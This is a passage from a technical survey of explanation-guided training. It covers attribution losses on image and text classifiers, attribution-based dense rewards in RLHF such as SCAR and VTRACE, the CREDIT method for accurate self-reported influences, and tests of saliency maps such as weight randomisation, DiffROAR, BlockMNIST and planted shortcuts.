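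On the VOC photo collection, adding boxes to only 1% of the training images (25 photos) raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1 by 0.3. But the loss trained this attribution directly, so the increase is weak evidence that the networks now relied on the objects, especially given the attention results in text. Accuracy gives only modest support. Some networks gained up to 1.4 points of F1 along with better-placed attributions, but most showed a trade-off. Rao and colleagues expected this trade-off because a background that helps in training also helps on test photos from the same source.

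They therefore used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds on artificial backgrounds. In the training images, all waterbirds are on water and all landbirds are on land, but in the test images either kind of bird can appear on either background. With boxes for 1% of the training images, the energy loss raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, averaged over four runs.

They then reversed the task, so that the network had to recognise the background and the loss favoured attributions outside the box. Accuracy on the same group of images rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. Bird and background always match in training, so both tasks have the same labels and the same ordinary network, which is why the two starting accuracies add up to 100%. That network gave the waterbird answer for 43.4% of these images. Training with the bird marked raised this share to 56.1%, and training with the background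 marked lowered it to 37.2%.

A general smoothing effect would not depend on which side of the box the loss favours, so most of this 19-point difference must come from the content of the masks. This difference is the best evidence here that explanation training can change which feature a network uses. However, planted confounders suit the method because one feature is wrong by design and a box separates it from the right one. Even with these advantages, the network misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land.

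### Gender classification in 2026

Right and wrong features are harder to separate in photos of people. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, collected 1,830 photos of single people, and the first author labelled each as male or female. Classifiers for this task often rely on background objects and other stereotyped cues. The researchers tried the 2017 loss, counterexamples made by distorting the background, and a hybrid of the two, in 22 configurations. They used outlines of the person instead of feedback from a human user.

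Most configurations moved the saliency maps towards the person. Only 2 of the 22 were more accurate than ordinary training, which got 74.6% right, and the worst fell to 62.9%. The better of the two reached only 75.4%, with counterexamples. Satriani and colleagues report a test set of 257 photos, but all their accuracies for ordinary training and for counterexamples alone are whole multiples of 1/118, which suggests that these were measured on 118 photos. If so, the gain is one more photo classified correctly.

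| Training | Overlap of saliency map and person | Accuracy (%) | Share of errors, men : women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.316 | 74.6 | 46.2 : 53.8 |
| Counterexamples, most accurate | 0.343 | 75.4 | 47.2 : 52.8 |
| Counterexamples, most overlap | 0.502 | 66.1 | 48.0 : 52.0 |
| Counterexamples, least overlap | 0.229 | 71.2 | 51.3 : 48.7 |

Satriani and colleagues also conclude that the methods can make the classifier fairer, because the errors became more evenly divided between men and women. But there were so few errors that one photo shifts these shares by a percentage point or more. The most even division came from the configuration whose saliency maps overlapped least with the person, so better focus on the person can't explain that result. The masks also cover clothing as well as the body, so they couldn't remove every stereotype.

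Lower accuracy on these photos does not necessarily mean the classifier is worse. If the background also predicts gender in the test photos, a network that ignores it loses useful information. A second test set without the usual link between setting and gender would show whether accuracy fell because the classifier stopped relying on the background or because it became worse at recognizing gender from the people themselves.

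### Should a model be trained to fit its saliency method?

A saliency method that describes the model badly gives a poor training signal. Pope argues for training the model so that the method describes it well, as well as looking for better methods. He noticed that the best-performing papers in his roundup tend to do this kind of training, whereas methods without this step usually bring small improvements on realistic tasks.

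His reasoning is that one could probably train a model to be harder to interpret, so it would be a strange coincidence if ordinary training made models as easy to interpret as possible. A good saliency map should also satisfy certain conditions. For instance, disrupting low-scoring parts of an input should change the output less than disrupting high-scoring parts. Training can enforce such a condition directly, as Ismail and colleagues' saliency-guided training does.

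The evidence for the argument is weaker than it looks. Pope counts VisFIS as an example, but its sufficiency and uncertainty objectives hide regions according to the human masks, not the network's own attributions. They make the network fit its saliency method only if the method already agrees with the masks, and that agreement was lower after VisFIS than after ordinary training. Pope's most striking case is a reinforcement learning method that trains an agent to depend only on high-scoring pixels, but the reported gains were so large that he suspects a confounder.

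Pope also concedes that enforcing these conditions does not guarantee correct saliency maps and can only rule out some definite errors. A network can meet the conditions on the disruptions used in training but fail them on others. Training on the conditions also makes them unreliable as a test, because a good score afterwards may show only that the network learned to meet them.

For this reason he proposes a test in which training rewards the network for using features without the saliency method detecting it. The experimenter marks every feature that could help with the task and penalises their attributions until all of them are close to zero. Accuracy should collapse if the method captures what the network uses, so if it stays high, the network is using features that the method has scored as unimportant.

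Ferreira and colleagues came close to this test by imposing hard limits, although the model could still use the words in the rationale. With the limit on last-layer attention, F1 on SST was 94.5%, no lower than after ordinary training, and most of the other attributions barely changed. The limit on attention rollout, which is harder to satisfy by changing one layer, lowered F1 by about three points.

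## How are attributions used to train language models?

Some researchers use attributions to train chatbots without having people mark the important words. They apply LIME or SHAP to the model that grades a chatbot's answers, and use the resulting scores to divide each grade among the words of the answer. They avoid manual marking because it takes a person nearly two minutes per review, and training a chatbot involves thousands of answers.

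The grades come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models to give answers that people like. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer with a single number, called its reward. The language model then writes answers one token at a time, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts it so that its answers get higher rewards. An added KL penalty keeps it close to the original model.

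The model receives a reward only when its answer is complete. If the answer has 200 tokens, one number has to serve as feedback on 200 choices, some good and some bad. Researchers call this a sparse reward because it arrives at only one step. The word has a different meaning for attributions, which are sparse when most features score zero. An attribution that credited only three of the 200 tokens would be sparse, but using it to divide the reward would make the reward denser, with feedback at three steps instead of one.

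### Dividing the reward

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divided the reward among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's last-layer attention weights, averaged over the attention heads. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, used LIME and SHAP instead. These give each token a score $\phi_t$, an estimate of its contribution to the reward. A softmax turns the scores into positive shares $p_t$ that add up to 1, and token $t$ receives

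$$r_t = w_1\,p_t\,R + w_2\,R\,[t = T], \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\phi_t}}{\sum_s e^{\phi_s}}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole answer and the bracket is 1 for the last token, $T$, and 0 for all others. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1, so $w_2$ is the part of the reward that still arrives at the end. If LIME and SHAP are both in use, each has its own shares and its own weight.

Koo and colleagues illustrate the scores with the answer "I like apples", which earns a reward of 2.1. Other combinations of its words also earn rewards, such as 1.2 for "apples" alone and 0.9 for "I like". The Shapley values are 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". The softmax turns these into shares of 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50. When SHAP has all the weight, the words receive those shares of the 2.1 reward, which are 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05.

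The softmax has made the division more even, and this effect can be extreme in a long answer. If an answer of 100 tokens earns a reward of 6 and every token's score lies between 0 and 0.12, the highest-scoring token receives at most $e^{0.12} \approx 1.13$ times as much as the lowest, so the attribution hardly affects how the reward is divided.

The softmax also discards the signs of the scores. If two tokens score −2 and +1, the answer's reward is −1, and the shares are 0.05 and 0.95. The token with the positive score therefore receives a reward of −0.95, while the token with the negative score receives only −0.05. Such cases may have been rare, since average rewards in these experiments were well above zero.

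Most of the obstacles to using LIME in a loss disappear when attributions are used in a PPO reward. PPO treats the reward as a plain number, so training doesn't require differentiating through LIME's sampling or feature selection. Speed is still a problem. Even with an efficient approximation to SHAP, the number of reward model runs can grow with the square of the answer's length, so a 200-token answer could need 40,000 runs.

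### Does it produce better answers?

Koo and colleagues first set the weight on the token scores to 0.8 by hand, then searched for better weights with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next weights to try. They ran 25 trials, each a short training run on 80 examples, and kept the weights that gave the highest average reward on validation prompts. The search therefore selects weights that raise the reward model's score, whether or not the attributions are faithful.

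They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, and a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from AI models. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning. The percentages are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

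| Division of the reward | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (single reward at the end) | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| SHAP, optimised | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| LIME, optimised | 57.6 | 56.7 |
| SHAP and LIME, optimised | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, optimised | 51.0 | 59.6 |

On HH-RLHF, every way of dividing the reward beat the single reward, which made the model slightly worse according to the judge. LIME with optimised weights did best, ahead of LIME and SHAP together. On UltraFeedback, however, plain SHAP did worse than the single reward, attention beat both LIME and SHAP before optimisation, and optimising the weights made LIME worse. The combination of LIME and SHAP is the only method near the top on both datasets.

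Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. Koo and colleagues give no margins of error for these percentages, but they report a margin of 4 points either way for one win rate on a subset of the prompts. The search was also unreliable. Adding attention as a third set of scores can't make the best possible weights worse, since its weight could be zero, yet win rates fell by about 5 points on both datasets. Koo and colleagues take this as a sign that 25 trials were too few. The optimised models may also have had slightly more training, because training continued from the search's best checkpoint.

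They also found that dividing the reward greatly reduced the error of PPO's value estimates, which predict how much reward is still to come. Almost any division would reduce the error somewhat, because part of the reward has already arrived by the middle of an answer and less is left to predict.

### Why the best policy stays the same

A natural worry is that a misleading attribution could teach the language model to write the wrong things. In theory it can't change what the best possible model would do, as long as the token rewards add up to the original reward. For the formula above,

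$$\sum_t r_t = w_1 R \sum_t p_t + w_2 R = (w_1 + w_2)R = R$$

Every possible answer receives the same total reward as before, so the policy (way of choosing tokens) with the highest expected reward stays the same. This holds only if rewards count equally whenever they arrive, as they usually do in RLHF.

Not all the published proofs take this route. Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues rely on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. It allows a bonus at each step equal to the change in a "potential", a number that depends only on the current state, which for a language model is the text so far. But the potential in Chan and colleagues' proof contains the final reward, which depends on text the model has yet to write, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. It is simpler to check the total rewards. In the basic version of Chan and colleagues' method, the attention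 shares are added to the original reward, so every answer's reward doubles. This preserves the order of the answers but weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. A second version mixes the two with weights that add up to 1, which keeps the total the same.

Koo and colleagues' proof uses the raw scores, but LIME's raw scores add up to the reward only approximately. Their conclusion still holds for the formula they used because the softmax makes the shares add up to exactly 1.

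The guarantee holds for any division of the reward, including a random one, so it is not evidence that LIME or SHAP scores are a good way to divide the reward.

Dividing an answer's reward among its tokens doesn't change which policy is best if the total stays the same, but it can change the policy that training finds. PPO judges each token by the rewards from that token onwards. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally harmless, because a token can't affect them. But here the reward is divided after the answer is complete, so a late token can change the shares of earlier ones. A rule could even give the whole reward to the first token. Every answer's total would stay the same, but PPO would have no reward for learning which later tokens to choose.

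Shapley values cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose an answer earns 1 if both of its two tokens are right and 0 otherwise. PPO then credits a correct second token with only ½, although that token decides the whole reward once the first is right. The correct choice is still reinforced, but too weakly. Leaving some of the reward at the end of the answer, as Koo and colleagues did with their hand-picked weights, reduces the distortion.

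### A comparison with an even split

If any division of the reward among tokens preserves the best policy, the obvious control is to divide it equally. *SCAR* (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards; Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included this control. SCAR gives each token its Shapley value directly, without a softmax, so a token can receive a negative reward. In one example, the language model continues the opening of a film review with a sentence about scenes that were disturbing but part of a powerful and moving story. SCAR gives "moving" +4.0 and "disturbing" −0.5, while attention puts much of the credit on the final full stop.

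SCAR can save computation by scoring phrases or sentences instead of single tokens. It also uses Owen values, an approximation that treats distant groups of words as single blocks. The number of reward model runs then grows with the square of the number of pieces of text, instead of doubling with each new piece. On a summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, although Cao and colleagues had the resources to run each only once.

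The table gives the average reward on test prompts over five runs. The three tasks use different reward models, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Task | Single reward at the end | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers (HH-RLHF) | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Splitting the reward evenly accounts for about a third of SCAR's gain on film reviews and almost none of it on summaries. On HH-RLHF, the even split did worse than the single reward. So SCAR's gain seems to depend on how it divides the reward, not only on dividing it. A stricter control would shuffle SCAR's values among the tokens, which would keep the division equally uneven but assign the rewards to the wrong tokens.

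A higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a better answer, because training optimises the reward model's score. A separate AI judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from the single reward 61.2% of the time, and to those from attention 60.3% of the time. For helpful answers, it preferred SCAR's 56.3% and 54.9% of the time, respectively. Cao and colleagues don't report a judged comparison with the even split, so it's unclear whether SCAR's advantage over it extends to the quality of the text.

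SCAR also assumes that a reward model can sensibly score an answer with gaps in it. Cao and colleagues fill the gaps with blank spaces, but reward models learn from complete answers, so part of a word's Shapley value may reflect how much removing the word disrupts the sentence. Cao and colleagues note that the assumption may also fail when the reward comes from a rule that checks only the final answer, as in mathematics.

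### Giving some tokens a stronger update

Attributions can also determine how much each token counts in training, without dividing the reward. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. Such models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a patch of the image may affect a word in the reasoning, which then affects the answer. A method that scores only direct effects would miss this, a problem that the paper's attribution method, VTRACE, addresses.

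VTRACE first uses the model's attention layers to estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later one. It puts these estimates in a matrix $\hat W$, scaled so that the largest is 1, and then adds up all the indirect routes:

$$\hat W + \hat W^2 + \hat W^3 + \dots = (I - \hat W)^{-1} - I$$

The square of the matrix covers routes through one intermediate token, the cube covers routes through two, and so on. The sum is finite because tokens contribute only to later tokens. Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 to the answer directly and 0.5 to a reasoning word, and that word contributes 1 to the answer. The patch's total contribution is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a police officer's cap that was important for the answer ranked 164th among 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by its single strongest route and 2nd when all routes were counted.

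The last step rescales the scores so that image and text tokens are comparable. VTRACE hides the whole image, the whole question or both, measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes, and splits this drop in likelihood between image and text.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated VTRACE with a removal test that tracks the likelihood of the original response. Across six benchmarks, its area under the curve was 18% lower than that of the best earlier method (lower is better). The test gives VTRACE some advantage because VTRACE's rescaling step also relies on changes in this likelihood. But leaving out the rescaling raised the area only from 0.187 to 0.200, while leaving out the indirect routes raised it to 0.273.

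Yuan and colleagues then used the VTRACE scores in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO has the model write several responses to each question, eight in this case. It makes the tokens of better-than-average responses more likely and those of the others less likely, and normally weights all tokens in a response equally. Yuan and colleagues instead multiplied the update by 1.5 for the 40% of response tokens with the highest VTRACE scores.

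Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 60.2% before reinforcement learning, 64.0% after ordinary GRPO and 65.3% with the VTRACE weights. Scores rose on six benchmarks and fell slightly on two. The biggest gain was 3.1 percentage points (28 of 900 questions) on MMMU, a test of college-level questions.

This is weak evidence that the attributions helped. If 40% of the tokens have a weight of 1.5 and the rest a weight of 1, the average weight is 1.2, so training also takes larger steps overall unless something rescales the weights. The comparison includes only the original model, ordinary GRPO and GRPO with VTRACE. It lacks a version that gives the extra weight to a random 40% of tokens, which would show whether it matters which tokens receive it. The argument about equal totals doesn't apply here either, because the method changes the updates and not just when the reward arrives.

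### A large model's attributions as targets for a small one

A third approach replaces the human rationales that researchers have used to train text classifiers with attributions from a large language model. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) runs LIME on Llama-3-8B to find which words in a customer's message indicate the correct category. It then trains RoBERTa, a much smaller classifier, on the usual classification loss plus the squared difference between RoBERTa's integrated gradients and the LIME scores.

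LIME's slowness matters much less here, because the large model doesn't change during training and LIME has to explain each message only once.

However, the paper finds that similar categories often share the words LIME scores highest. A request to set an alarm and a question about an existing alarm both contain "alarm", and a small model that focuses on this word will confuse them. The categories that LIME described with overlapping words were often the same ones that RoBERTa confused after ordinary training. Replacing LIME with SHAP would probably not help much, since the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.8.

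The proposed remedy, called class-aware attribution, puts the task instructions and the list of categories in the large model's prompt. It then masks words and fits a linear model, much as LIME does. The linear model predicts $-1/\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the large model gives the right category. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5 adds only about 1.2 to this value, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 50. If the large model is nearly certain of the right category for some masked messages, those messages will dominate the fit.

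The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on three datasets when it had only five training examples per category.

| Source of the target attributions | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 75.6 | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| RoBERTa's own integrated gradients | 77.0 | 79.1 | 89.6 |
| LIME on Llama | 77.1 | 78.5 | 89.2 |
| Class-aware attribution on Llama | 76.6 | 78.8 | 89.2 |
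| All three combined | 79.1 | 78.6 | 89.7 |

All the targets helped, but the large model's attributions helped no more than RoBERTa's own. For RoBERTa's own attributions, the researchers trained the model normally, computed its integrated gradients on the training data, and then trained a new copy to match them. These targets contain no knowledge from outside the training data and RoBERTa itself, so most of the gain may come from the regularising effect of having any reasonable target. A run with shuffled scores could test this. Combining all three sources clearly improved results further only on HWU64.

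The combination looked much better on Banking77 with the full training data and a harder test, in which GPT-4o had added misleading keywords from similar categories or replaced existing words with them. Accuracy on this test was 70.3% with ordinary training, 77.9% with RoBERTa's own attributions, 78.2% with the class-aware ones and 85.0% with all three. The researchers chose the test's keywords using class-aware attribution, so the test isn't independent of the method. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt the models trained on those attributions.

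### Training the attributions that a model states

A language model can also give an attribution in words, by ending its answer with a line that names the information it relied on. This line may sound plausible but be false. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) train models to make the line accurate. They get their labels by changing the input instead of computing saliency scores.

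CREDIT fine-tunes a model to report whether a user's suggestion influenced its answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney, and the model answers "Sydney". CREDIT runs the same question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counts as influential if the model answers "Sydney" at most once in those runs, and as non-influential if it does so at least three times. If exactly two answers match, CREDIT discards the case. A suggestion also counts as non-influential if the model's original answer differed from it. CREDIT then rewrites only the last line of the model's original response, to name the suggestion if it was influential and to state "none" otherwise, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

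Zhou and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on influential cases and the accuracy on non-influential cases. A model that always wrote "none" would score 0.50. Eleven leading models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66. CREDIT raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 0.49 to 0.86.

They also ran a control that most of the other methods here lack, shuffling the labels among the training examples. The score was then 0.50, so the gain came from the content of the labels, not from practice in writing the line. Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning produced a score of 0.74 for the reasoning but left the final line at 0.50.

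A much simpler rule, which names the suggestion as an influence whenever the answer matches it, scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The harder test includes only answers that match the suggestion, so this rule can do no better than chance. On that test, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

The training transfers only partly to other kinds of information. After training on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers, the model also improved on information in a question's metadata (0.51 to 0.75), but hardly improved on notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions (0.62 to 0.63). Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to name either a user's suggestion or nothing.

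Removing information and rerunning the model measures influence more directly than a saliency score does, but CREDIT's label covers only changes in the answer. CREDIT labels a suggestion non-influential if it only makes the model more certain of an answer it would have given anyway. Removing one source at a time can also miss influence when two sources support the same answer, because either one may be enough to produce it, and both would then count as non-influential. In the prompts with several sources that Zhou and colleagues tested, the sources always disagreed.

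Unlike an explanation penalty, CREDIT trains the model to report that a suggestion changed its answer. It does not make the model less likely to follow a bad suggestion.

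## How well do attributions reveal what a model uses when the answer is known?

To grade an attribution, we need to know what the model uses, which is usually what the attribution was meant to reveal. Removal tests help only partly, because blacking out the highest-ranked pixels makes a photo unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output may drop for that reason alone.

Researchers have therefore looked for cases where at least part of the answer is known. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an attribution map that looks the same when researchers randomize the weights can't show what the network learned. If researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and confirm that the network uses it, a good attribution should highlight the shortcut. Most of the tests below date from 2018 to 2022, and their networks are small or old by current standards.

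### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps on Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photos, and on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They replaced each network's weights with random numbers one layer or block at a time, starting at the output, and compared the map after each step with the original. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

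Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backprop is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird in one photo remained visible in the map after several blocks of the network were randomized. The rank correlation of the absolute scores reflected this similarity, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

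A short calculation shows how both results can occur together. With a black reference, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero. Suppose that 80% of an image is black, the other pixels are equally bright, and two networks have unrelated gradients. By absolute score, the black pixels rank last in both maps, and the rank correlation is about 0.98. By signed score, the black pixels rank in the middle of both maps, each bright pixel falls above or below them at random, and the correlation is 0. The visible outline therefore comes from the photo, not the network.

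Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their input gradients differed substantially from those of properly trained networks. Their integrated gradients differed mostly in sign and still showed the digit clearly, so an analyst could have mistaken them for maps from a working network.

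Even input gradients can show structure that has nothing to do with learning. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a uniform area, all nine are active or all are inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active positions differs, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

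A method passes the scrambling test if its scores change when the weights change, so even a program that returned random numbers seeded by the weights would pass. Failing is more informative, although a map that depends only on the photo and the network's architecture could still mark the right region by luck.

The test did not include LIME. LIME's maps would probably keep some of their appearance too, because the superpixel outlines come from the image. A fair test would have to compare the superpixels' weights and ignore how the map looks.

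### Retraining on the top-ranked pixels

Input gradients depend on the weights, but they may still rank the wrong pixels first. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the ranking with a procedure called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank each image's pixels by the size of their input gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. Set all other pixels to zero.
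3. Train a new network of the same type on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy of the "bottom" network from that of the "top" network.

A positive difference means the top-ranked pixels are more useful for telling the classes apart. A random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, because the new networks learn from images with pixels missing.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
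|---|---|---|
| Small network, SVHN (photos of house numbers) | positive | positive, higher by roughly 10 to 30 points at $k = 10$ |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | about the same as a random ranking for most $k$ | positive |
| ResNet18, ImageNet-10 | negative for $k$ below 40 | positive |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | negative for $k$ below 40 | positive |

For the two ordinary ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for recognising the image than those with the largest. Adversarial training reversed this, and training against stronger attacks increased the advantage of the large-gradient pixels. Shah and colleagues also cite earlier retraining experiments in which input gradients did no better than a random ranking, even though they pass the scrambling test.

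DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose a network trained on Decoy MNIST relied only on the grey patch, and an attribution correctly ranked the patch's pixels first. A new network trained on those pixels would predict the label from the shade, and one trained on the remaining pixels would predict it from the digit. If the shade still matched the label in the test images, both networks would be nearly perfect and the difference in their accuracy would be close to zero. If the shade were random, the difference would be strongly negative, even though the attribution would be correct in both cases.

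The negative results for the ResNets could have a similar cause. If many pixels carry overlapping information, the lowest-ranked ones may together give a rough version of the whole picture. Shah and colleagues accept that retraining can't be conclusive without knowing which features the network has learned, so they also built a dataset where they knew this.

### Gradients in the wrong half of the image

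Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two stacked blocks of 28×28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with diagonal lines and is the same for both classes. The digit is in the top block in half of the images and the bottom block in the rest.

Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their answers, so they almost certainly used the digit. Yet the input gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. After adversarial training, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

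Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this by putting the digit in the top block of every image. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and not the other block.

A smaller example shows how leakage works. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, all the others are zero, and the class is the sign of the non-zero number. The model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ makes no mistakes. When the signal is $x_1 = 1$, the three methods give these scores:

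| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ to $x_5$ | $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 each | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, "off" means zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The input gradient is correctly zero at the five positions that never matter, but it doesn't show which position determined this prediction. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the same kind of gradient, equally large wherever the signal might appear. When they trained networks on this data, the ordinary one had equal gradients on the first five positions, while the adversarially trained one had a large gradient only at the position with the signal.

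The gradient is technically correct, since the model responds to signals at that position and raising $x_2$ slightly would raise the output. Integrated gradients and LIME do better here because the empty positions are exactly zero. Their advantage would be smaller on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block has lines drawn in it.

Leakage complicates the use of gradients in training. If a mask marks the uninformative block in each BlockMNIST image, a gradient penalty discourages the network from responding to changes at that block's position. But the digit occupies the same position in half of the images, so the network has to respond there. The adversarially trained networks show that a network can learn to respond to a position only when it holds the digit, but early in training, before the network has learned this, the penalty also discourages useful responses.

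### Planted shortcuts in text

A researcher can plant a shortcut in text by, for example, adding a rare word to every positive review. If the classifier then relies on that word, a good attribution should rank it first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests attribution methods for text classifiers this way, and looks mainly at the top of the ranking because the top matters most for debugging.

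The paper criticises an earlier study for lacking strong guarantees that the planted words were the models' most important clues. If a model makes little use of the planted word, a method that correctly ranks it low is scored as wrong. The paper also mentions an experiment on film reviews from SST in which the shortcut word ranked first only 12 to 13% of the time.

How well a method did depended on the task, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* warns that a single-word shortcut can't show whether a method would find a more complex one. For example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. With the single-word shortcut $f = a + 0.6c$, all three methods rank $a$ first. Now suppose that the shortcut works only when two words occur together, so that $f = ab + 0.6c$. In a text with all three words, the scores are:

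| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| LIME, all masks weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Integrated gradients and LIME split the credit for the shortcut between its two words, so the ordinary word $c$ ranks first, even though deleting it would lower the output by only 0.6 and deleting either shortcut word would lower it by 1. Someone who looked only at the top word would find the shortcut with the input gradient and miss it with the other two methods. In the BlockMNIST-style example, the input gradient was the misleading method. A good score on one planted feature is therefore weak evidence about which method to choose for another.

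### Finding a confounder nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined the harder situation of a user who, unlike a researcher who plants a shortcut, doesn't know where to look for it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

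They first confirmed that the networks used these signals. They took images that lacked the signal and that a network had assigned to classes other than the one associated with it. They then added the signal and counted how many images the network reassigned to the associated class. They considered a network to rely on the signal if more than 85% of the images switched, and to be normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

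For images with a tag, they measured how visually similar each map was to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The table gives the average similarity for networks that relied on the tag and for normal ones. A useful method should score much higher on the networks that relied on the tag.

| Method | Hand: relies on tag | Hand: normal | Knee: relies on tag | Knee: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
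|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it nearly as much when the network didn't. On the dog photos, the input gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. Integrated gradients separated the two kinds of network well on the hand X-rays but hardly at all on the dog photos. A bright tag on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on it.

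Guided Backprop had the widest gap on the knees and the dogs, and nearly the widest on the hands, although it had failed the scrambling test. Part of that gap may come from the similarity measure, because an ideal map is blank except for the tag, so any map with a clean background will resemble it. Still, the two tests would lead a user to choose different methods.

All the methods did poorly on the blurred background. Blur is a property of a whole region, and a map that scores pixels cannot represent it. Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness in LIME, using sepia-toned photos as their example.

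To imitate a user who doesn't suspect the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps from the two kinds of network on images without the tag. They reasoned that if the maps looked alike, nothing would alert the user. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which is mostly "weak" by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has only one network and can't make this comparison, and two normal networks trained separately might differ as much. An attribution also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for images that contain the suspected signal, and for the class that goes with it, which requires already suspecting it.

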